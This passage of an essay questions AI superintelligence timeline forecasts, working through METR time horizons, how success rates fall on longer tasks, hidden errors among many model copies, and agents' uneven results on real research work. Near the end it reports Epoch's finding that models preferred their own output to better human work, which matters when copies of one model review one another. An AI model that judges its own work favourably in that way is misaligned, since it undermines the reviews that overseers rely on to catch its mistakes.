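The forecasts also change a lot. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reports that in December 2025 the same group moved its date for superintelligence to 2034. Under the group's model, the speed-up it now infers from METR's report had less than a 4% chance of happening. This makes the new dates seem less reliable, although the group deserves some credit for publishing the figure.

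### Where the claim matters

Copying doesn't depend on the claim, because a company can copy any program, including one that is bad at arithmetic. Faster hardware would speed up the copies without making them more accurate, as it would for a brain emulation. Superhuman calculation hardly matters, because the copies can all use calculators.

Unless forecasters assume that digital workers don't make mistakes, they have to estimate how much of the workforce will be busy with checking. Suppose 200,000 copies of a model each finish ten tasks a day, and 1% of the results contain a mistake that nobody notices. That adds 20,000 hidden mistakes a day to the company's research. People can't check two million results a day, so the copies have to check one another, and copies of one model are likely to miss the same mistakes.

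The scenarios also depend on AI having good judgment about which experiments to run, which the AI Futures Project calls research taste. Being fast and exact doesn't give an AI this judgment. A fast researcher with poor taste would mostly use up the company's computing time sooner, on poorly chosen experiments.

### Success half the time

The AI Futures Project originally based its forecasts on METR's time horizons, which measure a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model and estimates how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

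The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

This is extremely fast progress, but a worker who fails half the time isn't dependable. How long a task could the same model do with 80% or 99% success? Suppose its chance of going wrong is the same in every minute of work. Then

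chance of success = 0.5^(length of task ÷ 27 hours)

| Success rate needed | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes |

Even this is probably too optimistic. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which by the same formula implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. Its actual 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. This is probably because tasks of the same length vary greatly in how well they suit a model, so it fails at some short ones and succeeds at some very long ones.

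Forecasters know about this, and some have used the 80% horizon instead. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo had assumed this would require an 80% horizon of three years of human work, but lowered the requirement to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months at four months per doubling.

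A few months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon this milestone requires, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers. This measure seems better because it counts the time people lose correcting the AI's mistakes.

The measurements are also noisy. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a model whose horizon could plausibly have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR (2026) found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models see poorly. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

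### Uneven ability at real work

Companies' own records give shorter times than METR's tests do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from such data that the agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people with general programming skill, while a specialist who knows the code might need only a tenth as long. That would explain a factor of ten, leaving a factor of three or four. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, since a benchmark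 needs clear tasks that a program can mark.

The kind of work matters as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. They did best at monitoring, the task closest to the routine watching that Fitts would have assigned to a machine. But they still failed at about one monitoring task in five, so somebody needs to supervise them.

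The weakest results come from work that requires judgment. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answers, which is much easier for a sum than for a choice of research direction.

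The research group Epoch AI tried something similar with its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff had done and graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

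Hong found that in research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Calculators wouldn't have helped much with these faults. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* takes a similar view, based on trials of Fable 5.2 on jobs such as designing games and starting a business. It calls the model "almost" AGI and says the remaining gaps are harder to describe than the simple errors of earlier models.

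Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which hundreds of thousands of copies of one model do research together, and those copies would have to do most of the reviewing.
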